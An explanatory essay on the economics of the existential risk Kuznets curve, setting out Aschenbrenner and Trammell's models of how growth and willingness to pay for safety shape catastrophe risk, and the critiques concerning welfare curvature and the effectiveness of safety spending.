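# Does the existential risk Kuznets curve depend on treating safety as a luxury good?

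## The claim that growth first raises and then lowers existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Economic growth can make one more likely by bringing technologies that could destroy civilisation, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and less likely by making people rich enough to pay for protection against them. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger can grow faster than the protection while a society is still fairly poor, and more slowly later. In that case, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises and then falls, a path known as the existential risk Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner calls the rising part a "time of perils", after the astronomer Carl Sagan. During this period, faster growth makes the coming decades more dangerous but improves the odds of long-run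 survival, because it shortens the wait for a richer and safer world.

The economist Philip Trammell later joined the project. In a rewritten paper of the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explain why risk eventually falls: "Safety is a luxury." In economics, a luxury is a good on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. Whether safety is one depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. The spending then lowers risk only if safety measures work well enough. Critics doubt both that safety is a luxury and that spending more on it would lower risk, which raises the question of how much of the argument still holds if they are right.

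### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month over twelve months adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12. The chance of surviving the year is then e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, which leaves an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

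If the hazard rate δ stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, the probability of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner use roughly this rate for the present, following the economist Nicholas Stern.) The probability falls to 37 percent over a thousand years and to about one in 22,000 over ten thousand. Cumulative risk grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If the hazard rate instead starts at 0.1 percent a year and decays exponentially at 1 percent a year, cumulative risk over the whole future is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The probability of surviving forever is then 90.5 percent, the same as for a single century at the constant rate.

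For humanity to have any chance of surviving forever, the hazard rate must fall towards zero quickly enough. Suppose it again starts at 0.1 percent, but falls to half that level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, roughly in proportion to 1/t. Humanity then has about a 40 percent chance of lasting a million years, but cumulative risk grows without limit, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. The hazard rate can therefore follow the full Kuznets curve and still make eventual catastrophe certain, if it declines too slowly after the peak.

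"Survival" here means that humanity never destroys itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude natural dangers such as asteroids, citing an estimate that these together pose a risk of less than one in 870,000 a year.

### The environmental precedent

The shape comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution gets worse as a poor country grows and better once the country is rich. It is named after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for income inequality. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, explained the curve without assuming that people's tastes change. In her model, dirtier techniques yield more output. While people consume little, they value extra consumption highly and use the dirtiest technique available, so pollution rises in step with income. Past a certain income, they value the extra output less than cleaner surroundings and start to give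 some of it up. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) describe the resulting path as an upside-down V, with a sharp peak at the income where people begin using cleaner techniques.

Pollution falls after the peak only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough. Economists measure the speed of that drop by the curvature of the welfare function, γ. One percent more consumption lowers the value of a further unit by γ percent. Doubling consumption cuts the value of the next unit by 29 percent if γ is 0.5, by half if γ is 1, and by about 65 percent if γ is 1.5.

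The evidence on pollution is mixed. In *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Brock and Taylor (2004) judged the American emissions record unequivocal and the comparisons across countries much less clear, though generally supportive of an inverted U. *Beyond the Inverted U-Shape* (2026) reports no inverted U for carbon dioxide in any income group, using data from 69 countries between 1971 and 2014.

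Even where the curve appears, Stokey's mechanism may not be the cause. Brock and Taylor build a model in which society devotes a fixed share of its effort to abatement, and pollution still rises and then falls because abatement technology improves while growth slows towards its long-run rate. They also point out that, on Stokey's account, if cleaner choices alone reduce pollution, the share of potential output spent on abatement has to climb towards 100 percent, whereas most estimates put actual US spending at 1 or 2 percent of national income at most. Both problems remain when the curve is applied to existential risk. The hazard rate might fall for reasons unrelated to a growing willingness to pay for safety, and if that willingness were the only cause, it might have to grow to an implausible size.

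Aschenbrenner acknowledges that existential risk also differs in kind from pollution. Pollution in Stokey's model reduces welfare in each period, and a country that pollutes too much can clean up afterwards, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to do so. People who spend money to avoid such a catastrophe are buying continued life, so the argument relies on a different branch of economics to put a price on it.

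### Why richer people pay more for life

American health spending rose from 5.2 percent of the country's total resources in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) concluded that this increase in spending was a sensible response to getting richer. In the simplest version of their model, a person's expected lifetime welfare is the number of years they can expect to live multiplied by the welfare of each year. Extra consumption within a year has diminishing returns, while extra years of life don't diminish in value in the same way. So as income rises, the best use of the next dollar shifts from consumption towards staying alive. In most of their projections, the optimal health share passes 30 percent by the middle of this century.

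The result depends on a constant added to everyone's welfare, which most of economics can ignore. The constant doesn't affect a choice between apples and pears, but when one option is death, with a welfare of zero, it determines how much better a year of life is than death. Hall and Jones observe that many earlier studies had left the constant out. Those studies could then only use values of γ below 1, since above 1 the standard formula without a constant makes every year of life worse than death. This excluded, more or less by accident, the case in which health spending takes a rising share.

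Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, turned the same reasoning on growth itself: if the value of life rises faster than consumption, a society may come to prefer safety to further growth. In the 2011 working paper that preceded the article, Jones compares research to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea raises consumption, and a very rare one kills on a huge scale. With γ below 1 it is optimal to keep playing, and if the danger is to humanity as a whole, the game ends in catastrophe with probability one. With γ at 1 or above, people eventually become rich enough to stop. (In Jones's fuller model, where scientists can also work on life-saving technology, growth slows without stopping, for instance from 4 percent a year to 1 percent.)

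Some figures suggest that such a shift is under way. The economist Matt Clancy reports that drugs and medical devices have gone from around 2 percent of American patents to over 10 percent. But people mostly buy this kind of protection for themselves, and nobody can buy protection from extinction for themselves alone. The figures therefore show at most that people want more safety as their incomes grow, not that societies will act together to provide it.

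### Curvature and luxury

The link between γ and luxury takes only a few lines of algebra. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the welfare from a year of consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

which becomes log C when γ = 1. They set the welfare of death at zero and measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living, so that u(1) = 0. On this scale they put the present at about C = 9. A society four times as rich has C = 36.

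One more unit of consumption adds u′ = C^(−γ) to welfare. Dividing u by u′ therefore converts the welfare of a year of life into goods, and dividing again by C expresses it in years of consumption:

u/(u′C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1).

For γ = 1.5 and C = 9, this is (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, so people would value a year of life at four years' consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their scale to produce that figure, which roughly matches estimates of what people now pay to reduce their risk of death. At C = 36, a year of life is worth (6 − 1)/0.5 = 10 years' consumption. The table shows the same calculation for lower curvature and the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value of a year of life, in goods, rises when consumption rises by one percent.

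| Curvature γ | Value of a year of life at C = 9 (years of consumption) | The same at C = 36 | Income elasticity at C = 9 | The same at C = 36 | Elasticity at very high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.5 |

The value of a year of life is u/u′, the welfare of that year divided by the value of a marginal unit of consumption. When consumption C rises by 1 percent, u rises by Cu′/u percent and u′ falls by γ percent, so the elasticity of the value of a year of life with respect to consumption is γ + Cu′/u. As C grows, Cu′/u tends to 0 if γ is 1 or more, and to 1 − γ if γ is below 1. The elasticity therefore tends to γ in the first case and to 1 in the second. Safety remains a luxury at very high incomes only if γ is above 1.

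This depends on whether welfare has a ceiling. With γ = 1.5, u can never exceed 2, and it is already 1.33 at C = 9. Quadrupling consumption from there raises the welfare of each year by only a quarter, so a rich person has little to gain from more goods and a great deal to lose by dying. With γ = 0.5, the same increase in consumption multiplies the welfare of a year by 2.5. More consumption therefore remains worth some danger, and a year of life is never worth more than two years' consumption, however rich people become. In the borderline case of log welfare (γ = 1), the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption rises without limit, but ever more slowly relative to income.

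The table also shows that at C = 9 the elasticity is above one in every row, including the row where safety later stops being a luxury. One would therefore expect health budgets to rise now whether γ is 0.5 or 1.5, so their rise alone cannot establish whether safety will remain a luxury.

A high value of life leads to a falling hazard rate only if it raises spending on safety and that spending reduces risk overall. Hall and Jones show that the best share of income to spend on health equals the value of a year of life, relative to income, multiplied by the percentage gain in life expectancy from one percent more health spending. If that gain holds steady, the share changes in proportion to the multiples in the table. If the gain collapses because medicine has run out of things to try, the share stops rising, however valuable life has become. They call this a race between the two kinds of diminishing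 returns. Existential safety faces a similar race, but growth may also keep creating new dangers for the spending to offset.

The other step is to assume that one fixed function u describes people at every income. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate lifetime welfare from what Americans have been willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death. They find that it may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual calculation, which applies a fixed function to consumption, gives roughly a doubling. Their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate, and a rate four percentage points higher turns the fivefold rise into a fall of more than half.

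### The versions of the paper

Critics have responded to different versions of Aschenbrenner's paper. Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, finished a draft marked "preliminary" in September 2019. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, later issued it as a working paper, Aschenbrenner (2020). Both versions describe an economy that divides its scientists and workers between consumption and safety. In both, catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows too fast with the size of the economy.

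Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) replaced that model with a simpler one, in which a planner, an imagined single decision-maker, chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. In a footnote to a December 2024 version, they say they believe the new model withstands the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of the model in an earlier draft. They revised the paper again in December 2025, and Gan cites a text dated 5 January 2026. The wording of the main claim has also changed. In 2024 they held that acceleration typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Their claim that consumption and survival do not conflict covers only growth below that rate.

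## The case that growth makes humanity safer

The economy in Aschenbrenner's 2019 model has two industries. One makes consumption goods. The other makes safety goods, a broad category that runs from pollution controls to nuclear non-proliferation treaties and laboratory protections. In both industries workers produce the goods and scientists produce ideas that make the workers more productive. The planner decides how many people become scientists, and how to split workers and scientists between the two industries. The hazard rate is

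δ = k × C^ε × H^(−b),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and k is a constant. One percent more consumption raises the hazard rate by ε percent, and one percent more safety lowers it by b percent. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the danger of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons the world has, not on how many it has per person. The size of the economy therefore matters in itself. With ε = 0.4 and b = 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by 7 percent.

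Aschenbrenner infers from history that ε is probably larger than b. Output and man-made danger both grew greatly over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If b were larger, the danger should have shrunk. The evidence is weak, as Aschenbrenner admits, because nobody has good data on safety spending in this sense.

When ε is larger than b, a society that divides its people between the two industries in fixed proportions faces an ever-growing hazard rate. A planner with γ above 1 instead moves first workers and then scientists into safety as people get richer and value life more. If ε is not too far above b, these moves eventually outweigh the effect of a bigger economy. The hazard rate then decays exponentially, which leaves humanity some chance of surviving forever.

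Aschenbrenner simulates the model with γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, b = 0.3, a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent a year. With the remaining values, today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent and about 95 percent of workers are in the consumption industry. The probability of surviving forever, counted from today, is 19.3 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumed hazard rate. Halving the hazard rate throughout would raise the probability to 44 percent, and doubling it would cut the probability to 4 percent. Risk also rises for centuries before it falls. Aschenbrenner notes that this makes the prediction hard to test, because someone who looked only at the few hundred years around the present would see only rising risk.

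Growth in this model comes from population, because more people have more ideas. Aschenbrenner speeds it up by setting population growth at 2 percent instead of 1 percent for thirty years, which leaves the population permanently about 35 percent larger. The chance that humanity survives rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. For hundreds of years the hazard rate is higher than it would have been, so even excellent data from that period would make faster growth look like a mistake. But people also become rich sooner and move into safety work sooner, so the hazard rate starts falling earlier, and this reduces total risk by more than the initial rise increased it.

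A boom that later reverses instead lowers humanity's chance of survival. Aschenbrenner sets population growth at 2 percent for forty years and then at zero for forty, so that the population ends up where it would have been anyway. That chance falls by 0.17 percentage points, because the boom adds danger while it lasts and leaves no lasting wealth. A slump followed by a full recovery slightly improves the odds.

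### Technology in place of consumption

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad counts Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for a temporary time of perils, but objects that its hazard equation ties risk to the wrong variable, consumption. Consumption does endanger the climate, since people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But those who think existential risk is high mostly fear rogue AI and engineered pathogens. These dangers grow with knowledge of machine learning and biology, so slowing consumption would do little to reduce them.

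Thorstad argues that replacing consumption with technology in the equation would not settle the matter. Technology is an input to production in Aschenbrenner's model, and a proof about outputs need not hold for inputs. Technology also drives the safety industry, and safety technology can be dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection. Without it, no amount of labour will stop a large asteroid, but people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

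Trammell and Aschenbrenner responded with a new model, in which A stands for the level of technology. They measure it by the most that society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. The planner chooses x, the share of that potential consumption that people actually keep, so consumption is C = Ax. The hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β.

Potential consumption that people don't keep includes spending on measures such as pandemic detection, and also output that society loses by banning risky techniques.

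Suppose technology doubles, with α = 1 and β = 2. If people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level, x is one half and the hazard rate halves, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. They could also consume 41 percent more at an unchanged hazard rate.

This meets Thorstad's objection only in part. Better technology now raises the hazard rate for any given x, as Thorstad wanted. But because C = Ax, the same equation can be written as δ = k × C^α × x^(β−α), with consumption again in place of technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents the revised equation in this form. The more important assumption is that β is larger than α, which means that society can always offset more dangerous technology by giving up some of its benefits. Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that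 if β were not larger than α, the hazard rate could fall only if consumption fell too. Survival would then require consumption to fall towards zero, which they regard as another way for civilisation to end.

### Less time at each level of technology

Part of the case for growth needs neither a planner nor any view about γ. It concerns state risk, which accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and that technology passes through every level once, in a fixed order, and keeps rising without limit. Each level then contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add these contributions up by integrating over technology instead of time:

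X = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA.

Ten years at an annual hazard rate of 0.2 percent add 0.02 to cumulative risk, while five years add 0.01. Acceleration shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard rate there, so it cannot raise cumulative risk. The calculation doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the result holds for any value of γ.

Acceleration may still make the next decade more dangerous, because it brings riskier technology closer. But society was going to reach that technology anyway, and it now leaves it behind sooner. (The boom that later reverses is different, since society visits the riskier levels, retreats and has to pass through them again.)

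If technology grows at a constant rate g, cumulative risk is proportional to 1/g. Doubling the growth rate might cut it from 0.4 to 0.2, which would raise the chance of survival from 67 to 82 percent. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way, but a permanent one can make survival possible. For example, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, linear growth makes it fall like 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite, while growth with the square of time makes it fall like 1/t², which is fast enough.

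The result applies only when acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard rate together. If safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule while dangerous inventions speed up, cumulative risk can rise. The calculation also gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if progress has raised the hazard rate so far, then on this model alone, people who speed up progress are relying on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They introduce the planner to give a reason to expect a reversal.

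### When the planner starts paying for safety

At every moment, the planner weighs a little more consumption against a little more danger. Consuming one percent more adds to present welfare in proportion to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard rate δ by β percent, which causes an expected loss proportional to βδv, where v is the expected discounted welfare of everyone from now on if civilisation survives.

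While technology is primitive, the gain is larger than the cost even when people consume everything they can. The planner therefore gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises at αg a year. As technology improves, the danger grows and so does the value of the future, until on some date the gain and the cost are equal. From this switching date on, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep them equal:

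C^(1−γ) = βδv.

When γ is above 1, the welfare of any single year has a ceiling, so the value of the future, v, has one too. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 2 percent, v can never exceed 100. In the long run v almost stops rising, and the equation then requires the hazard rate to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). If consumption quadruples, C^(−0.5) halves, so the planner accepts only half the hazard rate. This is because another percent of consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, while they would lose about as much in a catastrophe as before.

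Consumption itself grows more slowly than technology, at g(β−α)/(β+γ−1), because part of every advance goes to safety. Multiplying by γ−1 gives the long-run rate at which the hazard rate falls:

g(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1).

With g = 2 percent, α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 173 years. The discount rate does not appear in the formula. A less patient planner starts later and tolerates more danger along the way, but the hazard rate eventually falls at the same speed.

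At the same parameter values, society eventually gives up almost all of its potential consumption for safety. The share that people keep falls by 1.2 percent a year in the long run, halving about every 58 years, though actual consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year. Brock and Taylor's objection to Stokey's model therefore applies here too. It has less force, however, because a ban on a risky technique reduces consumption without counting as spending on safety.

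Acceleration can also lower risk by giving a planner more reason to protect the future. If people expect faster growth, the future becomes more valuable even before the extra growth arrives. Once the switching date has passed, the planner therefore gives up more consumption for safety at each level of technology than it would without that expectation. A permanent rise in the level of technology also affects safety policy in much the same way as an equal percentage cut in the discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that making society richer therefore has a similar effect to making it more patient, which is what people who want more protection for the distant future usually call for.

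### How much difference growth makes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their own simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treat its seventy-fifth year as the present. They use the parameter values above, with a discount rate of 2 percent, and set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent. They also choose values that make the hazard rate peak around year 100, or roughly 2049, so the date of the peak is an assumption.

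In the newer simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. The 2019 simulation started from the same hazard rate but gave 19.3 percent, mainly because its hazard rate keeps rising for centuries. Today's hazard rate alone is therefore a poor guide to long-run survival. In the newer simulation, more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk from today onwards comes after the hazard rate peaks, during its long decline. Humanity's chances therefore depend less on the next few decades than on whether later societies keep giving up more consumption for safety.

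To measure the effect of growth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. The level of technology immediately rises by 22 percent, and so does the hazard rate, because the switching date has not yet come. But the jump skips the next ten years and the 0.011 of cumulative risk they would have carried. The probability of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard rate for the next twenty years, with growth unchanged, would raise it by about 0.8 points.

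### Why standing still is fatal in the long run

If technology stops advancing while some danger remains, the planner has no new wealth to spend on safety and the hazard rate stays constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than it is now, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one would presumably end badly.

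Growth that keeps slowing down can also be fatal. Suppose the level of technology is proportional to t^k, so that its yearly growth rate is k/t, which shrinks towards zero. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever only if k exceeds (β+γ−1)/((β−α)(γ−1)). This threshold is 5 at the simulation's values, so linear growth (k = 1) is far too slow.

Growth's advantage in safety takes a long time to appear. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years is about 14 percent if technology keeps growing and about 10 percent if it stops today. Stagnation is safer for more than 250 years. After a thousand years, the chance of survival is about 66 percent under growth and 35 percent under stagnation. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Their safety argument for growth therefore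 applies to people who care about survival over many centuries.

The December 2025 revision focuses on stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that a growing literature on the trade-off between consumption and existential risk assumes that a society is perfectly safe if it stops developing technology. That is true only if its existing technology carries no risk. If some of it does, further development can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner, as well as by making people richer.

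The revision also examines which growth rate would minimize cumulative risk. If all risk were state risk, no such rate would exist, because faster growth would always be safer. That changes when developing new technologies also creates transition risk. In a passage quoted by the business blog 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles their yearly danger, speed itself adds risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite. That rate is still above zero if there is any state risk, because the closer growth comes to a standstill, the longer society stays exposed to the dangers it already has.

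## The case that the result depends on tastes and on how well safety works

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 in their simulation. If γ were 1 or lower, the same planner facing the same technology would never make society safe enough to last forever, at any constant rate of growth. The result can also fail at γ = 1.5 if safety measures work poorly enough. Critics can therefore accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on both γ and how well safety measures work, and nobody has measured either at the levels of wealth where they matter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove many of the unfavourable results themselves, so the disagreement is mainly about which parameter values are realistic.

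### What fails when γ is 1 or less

The case for growth combines three claims: the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, humanity may therefore survive forever, and a temporary acceleration makes this more likely. In the revised model, where β is larger than α, these claims hold or fail as follows.

| Curvature | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving forever | Effect of a temporary acceleration on that chance |
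|---|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 | Falls exponentially towards zero | Above zero | Raises it |
| γ = 1 | Falls towards zero like 1/t | Zero | None |
| γ below 1 | Settles at a positive constant | Zero | None, but civilisation's expected lifetime can shorten |

The pattern comes from the planner's rule, C^(1−γ) = βδv. When γ is below 1, welfare has no upper limit and the value of the future, v, eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the rule holds only if the hazard rate δ is constant. When γ is exactly 1, the left side is always 1 and v grows linearly over time, so δ has to fall like 1/t.

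At γ = 1 and the simulation's other values, the hazard rate approaches 1/t, or about 0.1 percent a year after a thousand years. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is then about 10 percent, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise each chance to about 32 percent. Faster growth still delays catastrophe in this case, although catastrophe remains certain eventually.

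Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can lower civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1, because it brings a more dangerous state closer. With γ at 0.5, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 percent a year, at which civilisation lasts another 200 years on average. If technology instead stopped advancing at today's assumed hazard rate of 0.1 percent, the average would be 1,000 years.

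These cases don't matter to someone who cares only about surviving forever, since the chance of that is zero whatever anyone does. Aschenbrenner sets aside the hopeless cases of the 2019 model partly for this reason. But a person who also values a few extra centuries cannot ignore them, and if γ is below 1, that person may have reason to prefer slower growth.

### Survival close to the threshold

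Eternal survival is possible once γ exceeds 1, but very unlikely when γ is only just above 1. With the simulation's other values, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.1 percent a year at γ = 1.1, by 0.4 percent at 1.5 and by 0.67 percent at 2. If the hazard rate starts at 0.15 percent and falls at its long-run pace from then on, cumulative risk is the starting rate divided by the pace of decline, which gives the chances of survival in the table below. The middle column uses the simulation's β, and α is 1 throughout.

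| Curvature γ | β = 1.1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.01% | 21% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 21% | 80% | 91% |

These figures are only an illustration, because they hold the starting hazard rate fixed. In the full model, γ and β also affect when the planner starts spending on safety and how high the hazard rate climbs before then. The figures still show that it matters much more whether γ is 1.1 or 1.5 than whether it is 2 or 3. In the middle column, raising γ from 1.1 to 1.5 adds 48 percentage points, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds 11.

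Curvature also determines how growth compares with patience as a way of reducing risk. At the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose, a one percent higher level of technology late in the simulation lowers the hazard rate by 0.2 percent, while cutting the discount rate by one percent of its value lowers it by 0.8 percent. The two effects are equal only at γ = 3.

### When safety measures cannot keep up

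In the 2019 model, tastes affect whether humanity survives only when the danger elasticity ε is moderately larger than the safety elasticity b. In that range, survival requires the taste parameter γ to be above 1. If b exceeds ε, the hazard rate falls to zero at any γ, even if the share of people working on safety never changes. If ε is much larger than b, catastrophe is certain at any γ.

Where the hopeless case begins depends on how productive research is. Population growth of one percent enlarges both industries, which on its own raises the hazard rate by ε − b percent. More people also have more ideas, which in the long run raise output per person by R percent, where R measures the returns to research. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, those ideas lower the hazard rate by only b × R percent. Catastrophe is therefore certain if (ε − b)/b is greater than R.

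Aschenbrenner puts R between 0.5 and 2, and thinks the low end may be more realistic because research seems to have sharply diminishing returns. The 2019 simulation uses ε = 0.4 and b = 0.3, so the ratio is 0.33. If R is 0.5, raising ε above 0.45 with b unchanged makes humanity's case hopeless. Nobody can measure ε that precisely, and Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

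That verdict assumes that all consumption is equally dangerous and will stay so. A well-coordinated society could ban the most dangerous goods and live comfortably on safer ones, which would lower ε. The elasticities may also change as technology matures. If safety technology is weak now but will later become powerful, someone who measured ε and b today would wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. They could also be wrongly reassured if later inventions turned out to be harder to control.

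Other objections to the 2019 model seem weaker. It leaves out capital and treats people as if they lived forever, but more realistic assumptions would probably not change the main results. Almost everyone in the model ends up working on safety, which some readers find absurd, but monitoring the use of advanced goods might take most of the workforce if those goods were both wonderful and very dangerous.

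In the revised model, technology grows by itself, so the condition involving R disappears, but β must still exceed α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if α and β both equal 1, the chance of surviving forever is zero even with γ above 1.

They also prove more generally that, for γ above 1, the planner may stop consumption from growing if safety is costly enough, and that under fairly weak conditions the hazard rate then does not fall to zero. This is because, under the planner's rule, C^(1−γ) levels off when C does, so the planner goes on accepting a constant amount of danger. For the hazard rate to fall to zero, society therefore needs both a strong preference for safety and the ability to buy more of it while consumption keeps rising.

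The cost of averting man-made dangers may grow as fast as the economy or faster, which in the revised model would mean that β is close to α or below it. The progress that makes a country richer also makes weapons and engineered diseases easier to produce. Restricting a dangerous industry costs more as the industry becomes more valuable, and a richer country has more to lose if it disarms and its rivals do not. By contrast, the cost of deflecting an asteroid doesn't rise in step with the size of the economy, while the losses from an impact do, so growth makes that protection increasingly worthwhile.

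### Estimates of γ

Aschenbrenner says that most of the evidence puts γ above 1, citing work on asset prices, saving and labour supply. The labour supply study, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006), does not support this, because its main result is an upper limit on γ. If γ were very high, extra consumption would quickly lose its value, so people would respond to higher wages by working much less. In practice they don't cut their hours sharply, so γ cannot be very high.

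Chetty obtains an average γ of 0.71 from 33 sets of estimates, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. These figures assume that working more does not change how much people value consumption. Allowing for the largest such effect that seems plausible raises the average to 0.97. Chetty's evidence therefore counts against values above 2 but leaves open whether γ is above or below 1. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* nevertheless cites it again in support of γ above 1.

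Saving behaviour suggests higher values of γ. People with a high γ prefer steady consumption, so they change their plans little when a higher interest rate rewards waiting. In the standard model γ is the inverse of that response, so a response of 0.5 implies a γ of 2. Traditional estimates of the response are well below 1. Havranek, who analysed the published estimates together, argues that they are too high because positive and statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Correcting for this would raise the implied γ further.

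Studies of how people treat financial risk also tend to give high values, as do surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical gambles. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to delay. They found that published estimates are inflated here too, and after correcting for this, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

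The simulation's γ of 1.5 is within the range of this evidence, but so is 1. The methods also measure different things. In the models of existential risk, γ represents dislike of risk, reluctance to postpone consumption, and how fast life becomes more valuable relative to goods. A single number may not describe all three, and the argument about safety depends most on the last.

### What people pay to avoid death

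Economists measure that last quantity with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The value of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies of such trade-offs from ten countries and found an income elasticity of only about 0.5 to 0.6, so by that measure safety is not a luxury.

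Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, showed that low estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life conflict with the usual estimates of γ, because a high γ implies an equally high elasticity. Even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with the data, a mismatch Kaplow calls an anomaly. The welfare function in the revised model has the same problem, because it gives an elasticity above 1 at every value of γ as long as life is worth living. An elasticity estimate of 0.5 therefore conflicts with the function itself and cannot be used to infer a low γ.

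An elasticity of 0.5 cannot hold across very different incomes either. Suppose a person with an income of $50,000 has a value of statistical life of $10 million, or 200 years' income. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone with an income of $500 would have a value of $1 million, or 2,000 years' income, which is hard to believe of a person who can barely afford food. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) addresses the problem of applying estimates from rich populations to poor ones.

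Trends over time look more favourable to the luxury view. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to health spending, medical research, a sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules, and growing research on alternative energy. Clancy describes this evidence as correlational. Because economic growth also happens over time, these trends may be a better guide to its effects than comparisons between workers in the same period. But with the model's welfare function, the value of life at present incomes grows faster than income whether γ is 0.5 or 1.5, so a growing willingness to pay for safety today cannot show which value of γ is right.

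### Curvature at much higher incomes

All these estimates describe people at incomes that already exist. In the simulation, consumption eventually grows by 0.8 percent a year, which multiplies it roughly 3,000-fold in a thousand years, and survival depends on γ at that level and beyond. If γ were 1.5 up to ten times today's income and 0.9 from there on, today's wages and share prices might look much the same as if it stayed at 1.5, but the chance of surviving forever would be zero. γ could also be low at today's incomes and higher later, so neither Chetty's low estimates nor the high ones from finance can settle whether the argument is right.

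If γ is 1.5, no amount of future wealth could make a year of life more than 50% better than it is now, because welfare is already close to its ceiling. People who expect new goods and technologies to make life many times better should doubt that γ will stay at 1.5, and so should also doubt this reason for expecting the hazard rate to fall.

### The first dollars spent on safety and the last

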